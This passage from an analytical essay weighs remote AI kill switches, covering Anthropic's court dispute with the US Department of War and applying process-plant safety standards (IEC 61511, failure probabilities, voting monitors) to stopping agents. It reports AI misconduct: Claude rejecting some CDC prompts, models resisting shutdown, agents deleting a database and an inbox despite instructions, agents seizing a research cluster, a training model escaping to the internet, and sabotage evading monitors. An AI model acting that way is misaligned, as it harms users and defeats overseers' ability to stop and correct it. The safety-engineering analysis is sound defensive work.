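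The government did not rebut this. In the March 2026 *Anthropic vs. DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, Lin noted that the government's lawyer admitted not being aware of the department having any knowledge that Anthropic could change its products without consent. The department was still carrying out an audit. Its lawyers later argued that the real concern was a future update that Anthropic had deliberately "poisoned", not access to a running model.

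On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She held that the government had punished the company for its public criticism and denied it a fair process. She also held that the designation was arbitrary and did not fit the statute, which concerns covert sabotage by an adversary. Openly insisting on contract terms is not sabotage, and many suppliers of military software could hide something harmful in an update. The department remained free to choose another supplier.

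Four weeks later, in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), two of three judges upheld a parallel designation under a different statute, which covers manipulation by "any person" and not only by an adversary. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude and that these had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. The dispute over the military operation had also left the department unsure whether Claude would work when needed. Judge Neomi Rao had called the model "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

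The California record describes one case from 2025, in which the ordinary commercial version of Claude rejected some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

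Both courts were deciding whether the government had treated a supplier lawfully, so neither ruling settles whether developers should have overrides, but the facts are relevant to that question. A customer with enough bargaining power obtained a leading model without a remote override or developer monitoring, and it still did not feel independent. It worried about what Anthropic had trained into the model and what the next version might contain. Anthropic could not have known whether the department had broken the two prohibitions.

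### Replies to the autonomy argument

The best reply to the autonomy argument is that the right to take risks covers only risks to oneself. That right doesn't protect a fraudster, and harmful users are one of the two main reasons for keeping an override. Whether the reply also applies to shared defects depends on who could be harmed. If a faulty update only costs customers money, the developer can warn them and let them choose whether to keep using it. If the fault endangers other people, one customer's willingness to accept the risk doesn't settle whether the developer should intervene.

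Most organisations' decisions affect other people, though, and the developer isn't always the best judge of the danger. The pharmacy's patients are third parties, but the hospital knows more about their safety than the developer does and is legally responsible for it. The Pentagon dispute was also about third parties, the people a government might watch or kill with Claude's help. Anthropic thought the risk to them was too great. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority of the court thought the President and the Secretary of War had to weigh such risks. Harm to others justifies having a stop, but the parties can still disagree about who should judge the harm.

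Another reply is that customers agree to the override when they sign the contract. This is convincing for a customer like the Pentagon, which could negotiate its terms and had other suppliers. A small firm accepts the standard terms or goes without, and Windsurf's users had agreed to terms with Windsurf. Contracts can still give customers some protection. Robert Kirk, founder of the consultancy InterGen Data, told TechTarget that a supplier can remove a setting in a later release without breaking the agreement, whereas a contractual commitment continues to apply. He and others recommend clauses on notice, approval of changes and audits. Their advice was for customers who want to keep AI features out, but customers who fear losing a feature could also ask for notice and audits.

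Narrow, published triggers would answer much of the complaint about arbitrary power. When Amazon settled with the student, it promised not to delete books from Kindles in the United States except on four grounds:

- The user consented.
- The user wanted a refund or had not paid.
- A court or regulator ordered the deletion.
- The deletion was reasonably necessary to protect the customer, the device or the network.

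These terms would have ruled out what Amazon did in 2009, unless a court had ordered it. They don't address Zittrain's main worry, because a maker that has promised restraint must still obey a court. AI developers also can't list every danger in advance, and if they published precise detection thresholds, abusers would stay just below them. But a developer can publish the grounds for a stop without publishing how it detects them.

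Advance notice that service will end helps most when there is no emergency. Warning a fraudster a week ahead allows another week of fraud, but a developer that no longer wants to supply a competitor can easily wait several months. It makes sense to let developers stop a dangerous use at once but require long notice before they end service for commercial reasons. After an emergency stop, the customer should get an explanation and a chance to appeal.

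The statute in the D.C. Circuit case has a similar structure. An agency must normally notify a supplier and hear its reply before excluding it. In urgent cases it may hear the supplier afterwards, but it must always determine in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Anthropic complained in court that the government had acted without warning and had not considered milder measures. A customer that suddenly lost access to Claude would have much the same complaints about Anthropic.

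Unhappy customers can also leave, but some can do so much faster than others. The Treasury had removed Claude from its systems within about a week of the President's order. The Pentagon gave its own units 180 days, and Hegseth wanted Anthropic to keep supplying the department for up to six months, even though he had just called the company a security risk. These deadlines don't show how long the work took, but they suggest that a customer with deeply embedded systems would struggle with five days' notice. Customers who move to another hosted model also have to accept another developer's override. They would avoid developer overrides entirely only by running a model themselves.

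### Rented, bought and locally run systems

Zittrain's argument relies largely on ownership. People who have bought a recorder expect it to keep recording. A subscriber to a hosted model has not bought the model, and without an override the developer would have to keep running its own computers for someone it no longer wants to serve. The autonomy argument is therefore weaker, as a claim about property, for a rented service. The developer also has some autonomy, including the freedom to refuse work it considers wrong.

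Subscribers can depend on a product more than owners do. A firm that has built its accounting around a hosted model may be hurt far more by losing it than a household that loses a video recorder. Tethered goods also blur the distinction between owning and subscribing. Hoofnagle, Kesari and Perzanowski describe in the *George Washington Law Review* how the tether binds consumers to a continuing relationship with the seller after the purchase. Someone who buys a household robot with a hosted model owns the hardware but rents the model that makes it useful. The case for long notice and an orderly transition therefore applies to subscribers as well as owners.

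If a fault makes one of a robot's functions dangerous, buyers can reasonably ask the maker to disable only that function and compensate them for what they have lost. Customers have the strongest claim to autonomy when a model runs on their own machines, because an override there gives an outside company access to equipment it neither owns nor runs. A developer that wants this access must get the customer's agreement before delivery and justify the access by a specific danger to other people. Ownership does not give customers a right to endanger others, since a robot that is about to injure a passer-by is equally dangerous whether its user bought it or rents it.

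## Keeping the stop independent of the system it stops

Customers give up some independence when they accept a remote override, and they get little in return if the override fails whenever the agent does. Engineers at process plants have long faced the same problem. They assume the ordinary controls will eventually fail, and they try to make sure the same failure doesn't disable the shutdown equipment.

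### How a plant protects a pressure vessel

When a steel vessel receives gas through a control valve, a sensor can measure the pressure and a controller can move the valve to keep the pressure steady. Engineers call this the basic process control system. If the valve sticks open, it won't close when the controller signals it to, and the pressure will rise.

An alarm goes off in the control room when the reading rises a little above its normal range. The operator can then close another valve by hand or stop the compressor that supplies the gas. Either response requires time, training and a written procedure. Even in a well-designed system, operators typically fail to respond correctly one time in ten, according to Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE).

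If the operator doesn't act in time, the safety instrumented system trips. It has its own pressure sensor, logic and shutdown valve on the gas supply. IEC 61511, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for such systems, comes with official guidance, reprinted by the Bureau of Indian Standards as *IS/IEC 61511-2* (2008). One sample instruction in the guidance is to close a particular valve within five seconds when a vessel reaches 100 bar. Normally the plant can restart only after someone has reset the system by hand, because an automatic restart could itself be dangerous.

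If the shutdown valve sticks as well, the gas forces open a relief valve and escapes to a flare, which burns it. A spring keeps an ordinary relief valve shut, so it needs no electricity, software or operator, and engineers value that simplicity. Under the guidance, a plant that uses an electronic trip instead of a relief valve needs reasons that would satisfy a regulator, for example that no relief valve would be large enough.

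After that, the plant can only limit the damage. Ed Marszal, president of the safety consultancy Kenexis and a member of a committee that works on the standard, cites water curtains and scrubbers, which catch some of the escaping gas. The site's fire brigade and the local emergency services deal with the rest.

Each layer has to be able to deal with the danger alone, and soon enough. The guidance warns against relying on a pressure trip and a liquid-level trip together to prevent overpressure, since the pressure might already be too high by the time the level sensor reacts. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, a 2026 paper on protection at the CERN particle-physics laboratory, concludes more generally that even a reliable and independent barrier is ineffective if it responds after the harm has become irreversible.

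### What IEC 61511 requires

*IS/IEC 61511-1* (2009), published by the Bureau of Indian Standards, is identical to the first edition of the standard, from 2003. Under it, if a plant's ordinary control system was not built to the standard's own requirements, that system must be independent enough that it cannot compromise the trip. The two may exchange information and even share a sensor or a valve, but if a failure of the shared part would cause the danger, engineers must first analyse the overall risk and confirm that it is acceptable.

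If the controller and the trip share a sensor, a single fault can both cause the danger and disable the protection. Suppose the vessel's only pressure sensor gets stuck at a low reading. The controller opens the valve further to raise the pressure, and the trip does nothing because it receives the same low reading. The guidance describes this failure with a level sensor, and describes such sharing as difficult to justify even for the least demanding trips.

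Plants therefore usually give the safety system its own sensors, logic, shutdown valves and wiring. This also makes maintenance easier, because staff adjust ordinary controls often, and if the trip were part of the same system, every adjustment would need the stricter review that safety equipment gets. Where control and safety share a valve, the trip must override the controller. Engineers normally connect the safety system to a small electrically operated valve that cuts the power at the actuator, the part that moves the main valve, regardless of the controller's signal. The standard also normally requires a manual stop, such as an emergency button, that works without the safety system's logic.

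A plant may count ordinary control as protection, but only up to a limit. The 2003 edition of IEC 61511 let it claim that a control function reduced a risk by a factor of less than ten. The second edition, published in 2016, allows a factor of ten (Derbyshire, 2016, *The long awaited IEC 61511 edition 2*). Planners must therefore assume that the function fails at least one time in ten. A plant that wants to claim more must build the control system to the standard.

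The second edition also limits how many times a plant can claim this credit for one chain of events. The plant may count two protection layers that run through the control system, or only one if the control system caused the danger. In the example, the stuck control valve is a control failure, so the plant could count either the operator's alarm or the controller's automatic response, but not both if they run through the same system. Allowing even one relaxes strict independence, which Marszal recalls would have let only one thing per scenario pass through the control system. The committee found that too restrictive. HSE is more cautious and advises assessors to treat a control system failure as part of the cause, not as a failure of protection.

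A single event can disable several safeguards even when their equipment is separate. For example, a deposit can block both the relief valve and the narrow pipe to the pressure sensor. The standard requires engineers to check for these common-cause failures and to consider whether the layers differ in design and are physically separate. HSE extends the check to shared power supplies, cable routes, maintenance procedures and staff, since a technician who sets one sensor wrongly may do the same to the next.

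A second copy of the same device protects well against random breakdowns but poorly against design errors, because both copies contain the error. Using different designs helps, but according to the guidance, unfamiliar equipment can lead to more maintenance mistakes. Because a common cause can make two safeguards fail together, engineers can't simply multiply their benefits.

### Why many trips work by removing power

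Many shutdown valves close by default. Compressed air or an electric current holds the valve open against a spring, and the safety system trips by cutting the supply. A broken cable or a dead power unit also cuts the supply, so these faults stop the plant instead of leaving it unprotected. Engineers call this "de-energise to trip". Perez notes that it is the dominant industry practice but not a requirement of the standard. The drawback is that a power failure stops the plant even when there is no danger.

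Removing power doesn't always help. A runaway chemical reaction may need emergency cooling or an injected chemical to slow it, and both depend on a working supply. HSE considers such active measures particularly vulnerable to common-cause failures. If equipment doesn't go to a safe state when it loses power, the standard requires the plant to monitor the circuit, provide a backup supply and detect any loss of power. Otherwise someone could disconnect the trip and nobody would know until it was needed.

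An agent that runs on a hosted AI model resembles the spring-loaded valve, because it stops when the developer stops supplying the model's answers. Similarly, an agent loses its access to a bank or a database if its login key expires every hour and nobody renews it. But a stop command sent to a robot, or to a copy of the model on a customer's machine, has to arrive and take effect, so a broken connection is enough to block it.

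### Who can trip a plant

IEC 61511 sets out duties without assigning them to particular parties. Under the current edition (IEC, 2017), safety planning, project planning and national regulations still determine how the duties are divided among designers, suppliers, the operating company and contractors. The standard therefore cannot settle whether an AI developer or its customer should control a stop.

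Regulators rely on the site itself to manage safety controls and shutdowns. Operators of major-hazard sites in Britain submit a safety report under the Control of Major Accident Hazards (COMAH) rules. According to HSE's *Discipline guidance for assessment of C&I issues in COMAH reports*, the report should identify who manages the design and maintenance of the site's safety-related control systems. US rules are more explicit about who decides to stop. Perez reports that federal law assigns emergency shutdown to "qualified operators". After a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one.

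In practice, the company that runs the plant thus holds live trip authority, which it exercises through the operators on shift and trip settings it has approved in advance. The equipment's maker has no comparable role. HSE even treats a remote connection for diagnosing faults as a possible danger, because someone at the other end could start an unexpected operation or change a safety function. A site that wants such a connection has to justify it, assess the risk, and consider how to restrict what the remote technician can do and how that person will communicate with plant staff.

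In a refinery, the plant's operator usually holds the authority to trigger an emergency shutdown, so a remote override held by an equipment supplier would be unusual. But the developer of a hosted model runs it for every request, whereas the maker of a pressure sensor doesn't operate it after the sale. The developer is therefore partly an operator and has a better claim to shutdown authority than an equipment supplier does. When customers run the model on their own machines, plant practice favours leaving that authority with them.

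### Five ways to stop an agent

Engineers who bring AI into plants and laboratories tend to keep it from controlling the safety equipment. In *OperAItor* (2026), a language model operates a simulated chemical plant. It can change targets and start pumps, but it cannot override the protective logic. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) recommends treating an agent that controls instruments as a fallible operator and passing its requests through controls that don't depend on the model's behaviour. Both apply the plant rule that safety controls should be independent of the system they constrain, but a design choice and a recommendation don't prove that this prevents accidents.

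The same test works for office agents. For each safeguard, the designer asks what it has in common with the agent it is supposed to stop:

| Safeguard | What it shares with the agent | What it can do without |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction in the model's prompt | The model itself and everything the model reads | Nothing |
| Monitor built on the same model | Training, blind spots, usually the developer's servers, and often the same input | The particular copy that is acting |
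| Permission limit in the surrounding program | The program, its machine and its keys | The model's cooperation |
| Deployer's own cut-off | Often the deployer's network, administrator accounts and staff | The model's cooperation and usually the developer's help |
| Developer's remote stop | The developer's servers and staff; on a customer's machine or a device, also the connection and the software that receives the command | The user's cooperation and, for a hosted model, the deployer's equipment |

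An instruction such as "stop when you are told to" has the same weakness as the controller's signal to the stuck valve, because both rely on the part that has failed. Experiments have found models resisting shutdown even when instructed to allow it. Perez takes this as evidence that models can resist, not that they commonly do.

Agents have also ignored instructions outside experiments. The America First Policy Institute, a US policy organisation, recounts that in July 2025 an agent from the start-up Replit deleted a live database although its user had explicitly told it not to. In a later case, an agent began deleting the email inbox of Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence. It continued despite many attempts to stop it, until Yue ran to her desktop computer and shut the agent down there. Instructions are still worth giving because they prevent many ordinary mistakes,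 but a designer shouldn't count them as an independent layer.

A monitor built on the same model as the agent has many of the same weaknesses. It can still help when something particular to one conversation has led the agent astray, because the monitor starts without that history, but it doesn't help much if the model is generally bad at recognising, say, a certain type of fraud. If both read a web page with hidden instructions, both may follow them. A monitor based on another developer's model would share fewer weaknesses with the agent, though probably still some.

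A stop's independence can depend as much on its input as on its model. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes an AI system that helps operators understand a hydrogen leak, while a separate, conventional system carries out the emergency shutdown, so an AI error cannot disable it. But the two systems use the same input, and a faulty sensor could both mislead the operators and keep the shutdown from triggering. Likewise, a monitor that checks payments against the bank's records is more independent than one that reads only the agent's own report of its actions.

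Permission limits are more robust because they sit in the program that carries out the model's requests, not in the model. That program is conventional software, as Perez notes, so conventional measures can stop it whatever the model writes. If the program refuses payments above €1,000, the model can't change that by repeating the request. But an agent that can run commands on the machine where the limit is stored might be able to change it, so the limit is safer on a separate machine or at the bank.

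The stop also has to cover every route through which the AI system can act. The recommendations for scientific facilities describe a lock that prevents agents, people and scripts from changing an instrument's settings at the same time. Software that connects directly to the instruments through EPICS, a widely used control system, can bypass the lock unless the facility also enforces it deeper in the control system or in the devices. Similarly, an agent with a payment limit in one program can bypass that limit if it has a working bank password in another.

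HSE distinguishes interlocks, which block actions that could start an accident, from trips, which detect that something has already gone too far and bring the plant to a safe state. A permission limit is an interlock. It will stop one payment of €50,000 but not fifty fraudulent payments of €900, unless someone has also set a limit on the total. A separate trip has to detect the pattern and halt the agent.

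The deployer's cut-off can stay independent of the agent if it doesn't run through the agent's own program. A stop button on the agent's web page may fail when the program hangs, but switching off the machine or having the bank cancel a key will still work. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends the same independence for robots and laboratory equipment, where emergency stops should still work if the model, the network or the program that coordinates the agent fails. The deployer often can't have different people set up the agent and decide whether it is misbehaving. If one employee does both, that person's mistake can defeat both the set-up and the stop.

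Of these safeguards, only the developer's remote stop works without help from anyone in the customer's organisation. With a hosted model, it still works if the customer's program, network and staff have all failed, and a fraudster can't switch it off.

A developer's override is less independent when the danger is a defect in the model. The company that has to find the defect also built the model, and its monitoring may rest on the same mistaken assumptions as the tests that missed the defect. IEC 61511 limits the protection that can be credited to a control system that caused the danger, and developers' claims about their own overrides deserve similar caution. Reports from customers and outsiders reduce the problem because they don't depend on the developer's view of its product. Once someone has recognised the defect, the developer can still withdraw the model reliably if the withdrawal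 doesn't depend on that model.

For a hosted model, the deployer's cut-off and the developer's stop have little in common, so a customer with both is much better protected than one with two of the same kind. British inspectors are supposed to look closely at any site that relies on a safety instrumented system alone to reduce a risk. A company that relies on its AI developer alone to notice and stop every problem would deserve the same scrutiny.

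### The objection that an agent's dangers are unknown

A critic could argue that methods from process plants give a false sense of security when companies apply them to AI. Plant engineers know that too much pressure bursts a vessel, and they can measure pressure, but no instrument measures fraud or an agent's intentions. An agent may also do something harmful that no one has thought of.

The objection is right about triggers. IEC 61511 requires a trip point and a defined safe state for each safety function, and nobody can yet specify either for many of the harms an agent could cause. *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (2026) is one attempt to make the dangers easier to list. It divides an agent system into layers, from people's goals down to physical machinery, and considers five ways each layer can fail: corruption, delay, omission, replay and abuse of the links between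 layers. The same scheme can describe a warehouse robot, a medical agent and a banking assistant, and it can help a designer notice that two safeguards depend on the same layer. But a designer who knows how a layer can fail still doesn't know how often it will, and the harm may come from a layer that is working exactly as designed.

The objection is much weaker against independence itself, because building a stop that doesn't fail along with the agent takes much less understanding of the danger than deciding when to stop the agent. A relief valve opens whether the pressure comes from a stuck valve, a fire or an unexpected reaction. Cancelling an agent's bank key blocks its payments, whatever led the agent to make them.

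A company can measure many of an agent's effects even if it can't measure the agent's reasons. It can count the money the agent spends, the records it deletes and the outside addresses it contacts, and set limits on each. These limits will miss harms that look like normal work, such as bad medical advice, and will sometimes stop legitimate work, but they are more dependable than asking the agent. HSE has similar advice for chemical reactors. It recommends measuring the force needed to turn a stirrer's shaft rather than the shaft's speed, because the speed can look normal even if the blades have fallen off.

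Plants are also less predictable than the objection implies. IEC 61511 states that engineers can assess many systematic causes of failure, such as design errors, only qualitatively. Engineers therefore credit each safeguard with less risk reduction and use several different ones. AI developers who understand their systems even less have more reason to do the same.

The most important difference from an industrial plant is that a capable agent may try to get around the stop. A plant engineer mainly has to ask whether one event could disable both the process control and the trip, although attackers have targeted safety systems too. The designer of a stop for an agent must also ask whether the agent could reach it, for instance with a password it holds or finds. The OpenAI agents that took over a research cluster in July 2026 could have reached any stop controlled from that cluster. Perez concludes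 that a stop must rest on controls that the agent cannot alter, disable or get around. A developer would therefore have to run the stop from machines and accounts that no agent can use, including the agents its own staff rely on.

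## How reliable the stop must be, with worked numbers

A stop that is independent of the agent can still fail. Its monitor may miss the danger, the person on duty may hesitate, or the command may never arrive. Process plants measure this risk with the probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that a safety function does not work when it is needed. A shutdown valve with a PFD of 0.01 fails on average once in every hundred demands.

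### How plants set a target

Engineers start with two frequencies: how often the danger would arise, and how often the company can tolerate the harm. Each independent layer of protection lets only a fraction of the dangers through, so the target is:

frequency of the danger × PFD of each independent layer ≤ tolerable frequency of the harm

Suppose the pressure in a vessel would rise too far once in ten years, and the company can tolerate a burst once in 10,000 years. All the layers together must then fail no more than once in a thousand demands. If the relief valve has a PFD of 0.01, the automatic trip needs a PFD of 0.1 or lower.

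What counts as tolerable is a judgement. IEC 61511 links it to the current values of society, and mentions a principle common in many countries that companies should keep adding protection until the cost is out of proportion to the benefit. A company that deploys an AI agent also has to choose a figure, and the people its agent could harm might choose a stricter one.

The required PFD determines the safety integrity level (SIL). The Bureau of Indian Standards reprint of the 2003 edition gives four levels for functions that a plant rarely needs:

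| Level | PFD | Factor by which it reduces the risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

"Rarely" means no more than once a year, according to HSE. For functions needed more often, the standard's measure is dangerous failures per hour instead, because the plant would probably need a broken trip before a test revealed the fault.

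A SIL describes a complete safety function, from the sensor to the valve. A single component has no SIL of its own outside the function it serves, according to guidance reprinted by the Bureau of Indian Standards. A software company therefore can't sell a "SIL 2 kill switch", since the level would also depend on the monitor, the staff and the network. According to the standard, plants should avoid relying on a single SIL 4 function where they can, because such reliability is hard to achieve and maintain.

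### Proof tests and voting

A shutdown valve may stand open for years, so it can stick without anyone noticing. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* explains that the chance of such a hidden failure grows until somebody finds and repairs it. Plants therefore run proof tests, in which staff check the equipment for faults it doesn't report itself.

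Suppose hidden dangerous failures occur at a steady rate λ, and staff test the valve every T years. At a time t after a test, the chance that the valve has failed unnoticed is roughly λt, as long as that number is small. It climbs from zero just after one test to λT just before the next, so the average is:

PFD ≈ λT / 2

A valve that develops a hidden fault once in fifty years has a λ of 0.02 per year. Its PFD is 0.01 with a yearly test and 0.0025 with a test every three months. A developer can test a remote stop in much the same way, by ordering a stop on a test account and checking that the agent halts.

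The formula assumes that the test finds every fault, but HSE has seen tests that miss some. A test would destroy some parts, such as canisters of explosion-suppressing powder. Staff cannot test others in the usual way while the plant is running, or without endangering themselves. Similarly, a drill on a test account may not reveal that the command fails for a large customer with hundreds of agents. If the yearly test finds only 90% of the valve's hidden faults and the rest persist for ten years, the PFD nearly doubles, from 0.01 to 0.019.

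Plants can also install several devices. In a one-out-of-two arrangement, either of two channels can trip the plant, so the arrangement fails only when both have hidden faults. The chance of that at time t is (λt)², which averages (λT)²/3 between tests. In a two-out-of-three arrangement, it takes two of three channels to trip the plant, so any two hidden faults in different channels cause a failure. Because there are three possible pairs, the PFD is about three times as high, or (λT)².

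For the valve with a yearly test, this gives 0.00013 for one-out-of-two and 0.0004 for two-out-of-three, compared with 0.01 for a single valve. These figures assume that the channels fail separately. If one hidden fault in ten affects every channel at once, these shared faults add 0.001 to both results, more than the separate faults contribute in either arrangement.

The official guidance gives an example of the same problem on a larger scale. A shutdown system with three sensors and two valves has a PFD of 0.000305, which reduces the risk by a factor of about 3,300. According to the guidance, two such systems would not reduce it by a factor of ten million, because both might share a design mistake, a badly trained technician or a frozen air line. The guidance suggests making the second system a simple relay system, which has a higher PFD of 0.0077 but less in common with the first. In theory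 the two together reduce the risk by a factor of 430,000, and in practice by somewhat less.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A manufacturer uses an AI agent to pay invoices. Once every two years, or 0.5 times a year, something goes wrong that would lead the agent to send a series of payments to fraudsters unless it is stopped. The manufacturer can tolerate an unstopped series once in 400 years, or 0.0025 times a year. Its safeguards together may therefore have a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of at most 0.0025 / 0.5 = 0.005.

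The manufacturer's bank enforces a local spending limit with a PFD of 0.05. The developer's remote stop can therefore have a PFD of at most 0.005 / 0.05 = 0.1.

The remote stop works only if the developer detects the danger, someone decides in time, and the command gets through. In the first design, the probability is 0.05 that detection fails, 0.1 that the decision comes too late, and 0.02 that the link fails. The chance that at least one step fails is 1 − (0.95 × 0.90 × 0.98), or about 0.16, so the design misses its target. If the developer cuts the chance of a late decision to 0.01, the overall chance of failure falls to about 0.08, which meets the target.

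| | First design | Better decisions | Better decisions, with a shared cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missed detection | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Late decision | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Failed link | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| PFD of the remote stop alone | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| PFD of both safeguards together | 0.008 | 0.004 | 0.014 |
| Unstopped series of payments | once in 250 years | once in 510 years | once in 140 years |
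| Meets the target of 0.005? | No | Yes | No |

In the last column, the bank's limit and the developer's monitor both ignore payments to suppliers on an approved list. If there is a 0.01 chance that a fraudster has got onto the list, there is the same chance that both safeguards fail together, and the total rises to about 0.014. Even a perfect remote stop would leave the 0.01, which is twice the permitted total. The manufacturer has to reduce the chance of the shared failure to about 0.001 or give the two safeguards separate lists.

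Companies often discover such connections only after something breaks. In July 2025 OpenAI made a faulty change to a cluster of computers that mainly managed low-priority work. According to OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search* (2025), the cluster also managed some of the models that served customers, so one model's API had problems for about 20 minutes and ChatGPT's search function had problems for about 35 minutes.

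One unstopped series in 400 years may be acceptable to one manufacturer, but a developer with 10,000 such customers would average 25 a year across them. To limit the total to one in 400 years, each customer's safeguards would need a combined PFD of 0.0000005, far beyond SIL 4. A developer that publishes a reliability target should therefore state whether the target applies to each customer or to all of them together.

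### How much credit a person can get

Most of the improvement in the example comes from assuming that a person who decides too late one time in ten can learn to be late only one time in a hundred. HSE, the regulator, would be sceptical, because it usually assumes one in ten for operators. It accepts nothing better than one in a hundred, the figure the second design relies on, even where a plant has taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training and keeps checking that they work.

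A plant takes on more duties if it claims more than the usual credit for an alarm that depends on a person. Under HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, such an alarm counts as a safety instrumented system once the claimed PFD is below 0.1. The definition of *Safety Related Alarm* from EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, applies that threshold to the whole function, including the person. In the first design, detection and decision together already fail about 14% of the time, so the developer could not claim even a tenfold reduction in risk. The same would be true of many monitors that alert an on-call employee.

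One remedy is to make stopping the default, as OpenAI does with its 30-minute limit for clearing internal alerts. The stop then no longer fails because an employee is asleep, but it still fails if an employee wrongly dismisses the alert, as happened at OpenAI on 27 June 2026.

Automatic stops can fail too. In September 2026, a model in training at OpenAI reached the internet through a loophole. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours. One failure isn't enough to estimate a failure rate, but it is a reason to test the automatic stop as thoroughly as the monitor.

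### Whether the stop comes in time

A stop that comes too late counts as a failure, so its PFD depends on how fast the danger develops. IEC 61511 requires designers to specify how quickly a safety system must bring the plant to a safe state. For equipment that must continuously control a danger, it requires the plant to detect and respond to a fault before the fault can cause an accident.

OpenAI's *Control Room* (November 2026) gives one of the few concrete figures for AI. It describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop a job. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains the steps. The monitoring system sends Control Room the job's identification number. When the job next requests output from a model, the server checks whether the job still has permission and refuses if it does not. The delay comes from a cache,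 a temporary store of earlier permissions, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate it.

Control Room covers OpenAI's own research work, such as training and evaluating models. OpenAI's services for customers run on a more centralised system with separate means of taking a model down, according to 凤凰网. *Managing frontier AI risk*, an OpenAI overview from the same month, also treats research, internal use and release to customers as separate stages. The 35-second figure therefore doesn't measure how fast OpenAI could stop a customer's agent.

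Even for research jobs, the stopping time is measured only from when a person or an automated system decides to stop. Suppose the manufacturer's agent sends €900 to a fraudster every ten seconds. In 35 seconds it makes three payments. If staff first spend 30 minutes considering the alert, the agent makes about 180 payments and the manufacturer loses about €165,000. In the September incident, it took 15 minutes to detect the problem and another two and a half hours to stop it. With those delays, the agent would make nearly 1,000 payments, worth about €890,000.

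If the manufacturer can afford to lose at most €20,000, the agent must stop within about 220 seconds. The command takes 35 seconds to take effect, which leaves about three minutes to detect the problem and decide to stop the agent. An employee on call at night will rarely manage that, so the system would have to pause payments automatically and let the employee review them afterwards.

### False stops

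If a developer stops agents on weaker evidence, it will miss fewer dangers but stop more agents that are doing nothing wrong. Plant engineers call an unnecessary stop a "spurious trip", and IEC 61511 requires them to specify how many are acceptable.

Suppose the manufacturer's agent carries out 1,000 tasks a year and every alarm stops it automatically. A monitor that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless tasks causes about one false stop a year. The developer could make the monitor more sensitive, so that it misses 1% of dangers instead of 5% but wrongly flags 1% of harmless tasks instead of 0.1%. This would reduce the PFD of the remote stop in the second design from 0.08 to 0.04.

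Because the bank's limit already catches most of the dangers, the more sensitive monitor would prevent only about one additional series of fraudulent payments in a thousand years. It would also cause ten false stops a year instead of one, which is roughly 9,000 additional false stops for each series it prevents. That is probably too many if the danger is a loss of money, but it might be acceptable for an agent that could release toxic gas.

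Voting can reduce this conflict. The following table shows what would happen if each monitor missed 5% of dangers, wrongly flagged 1% of harmless tasks, and made its mistakes independently of the others:

| Arrangement | Dangers missed | False alarms per 1,000 harmless tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One monitor | 5% | 10 |
| Either of two monitors can stop the agent | 0.25% | 20 |
| Two of three monitors must agree | 0.7% | 0.3 |

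Two-out-of-three is better than a single monitor on both counts. The gain shrinks quickly if the monitors share blind spots.

A designer also has to decide what happens when the stop breaks. 凤凰网 reports that if Control Room fails, or if someone switches it off or tampers with it, research jobs get no more output until the service returns. If the manufacturer's agent worked this way, a failed link would no longer count as a missed stop, and the PFD of the remote stop would fall from 0.08 to 0.06. But every link failure would interrupt payments, and a developer that applied the same rule to all its customers could stop all of them at once.

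### Failures that are not random

Critics can object that this arithmetic was made for parts that wear out. A software fault causes the same failure whenever certain conditions arise, rather than at a steady rate, and an attacker or a hostile agent will look for those conditions. A monitor that misses 5% of ordinary frauds may miss every fraud by someone who has learned how to phrase the requests.

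IEC 61511 reflects much of this. Engineers can predict the rates of random hardware failures, but for software the standard relies mainly on rules about how people specify, write, test and change it. The standard also restricts AI in safety equipment. If a plant wants to use a general-purpose controller for a SIL 2 function because the controller has worked well elsewhere, a formal assessment must show, among other things, that it doesn't use AI.

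AI monitors' failures can be far from random. In Anthropic's sabotage test, half of the attacks escaped detection in all ten trials. A monitor that randomly missed half of all attacks would miss the same one ten times in a row only about once in a thousand cases. The monitors evidently had a consistent weakness against certain attacks, so running them again would have helped very little.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured, evidence-based arguments that a training run is safe, but acknowledges that these are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each advance in capability brings new complexity.

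The objection means that a figure such as 0.004 can't predict what a determined attacker will achieve, but the calculation is still useful. Ordinary failures such as broken links and sleeping staff happen whether or not there is an attacker. A design that can't meet its target against those failures alone isn't good enough, and the first design can't.

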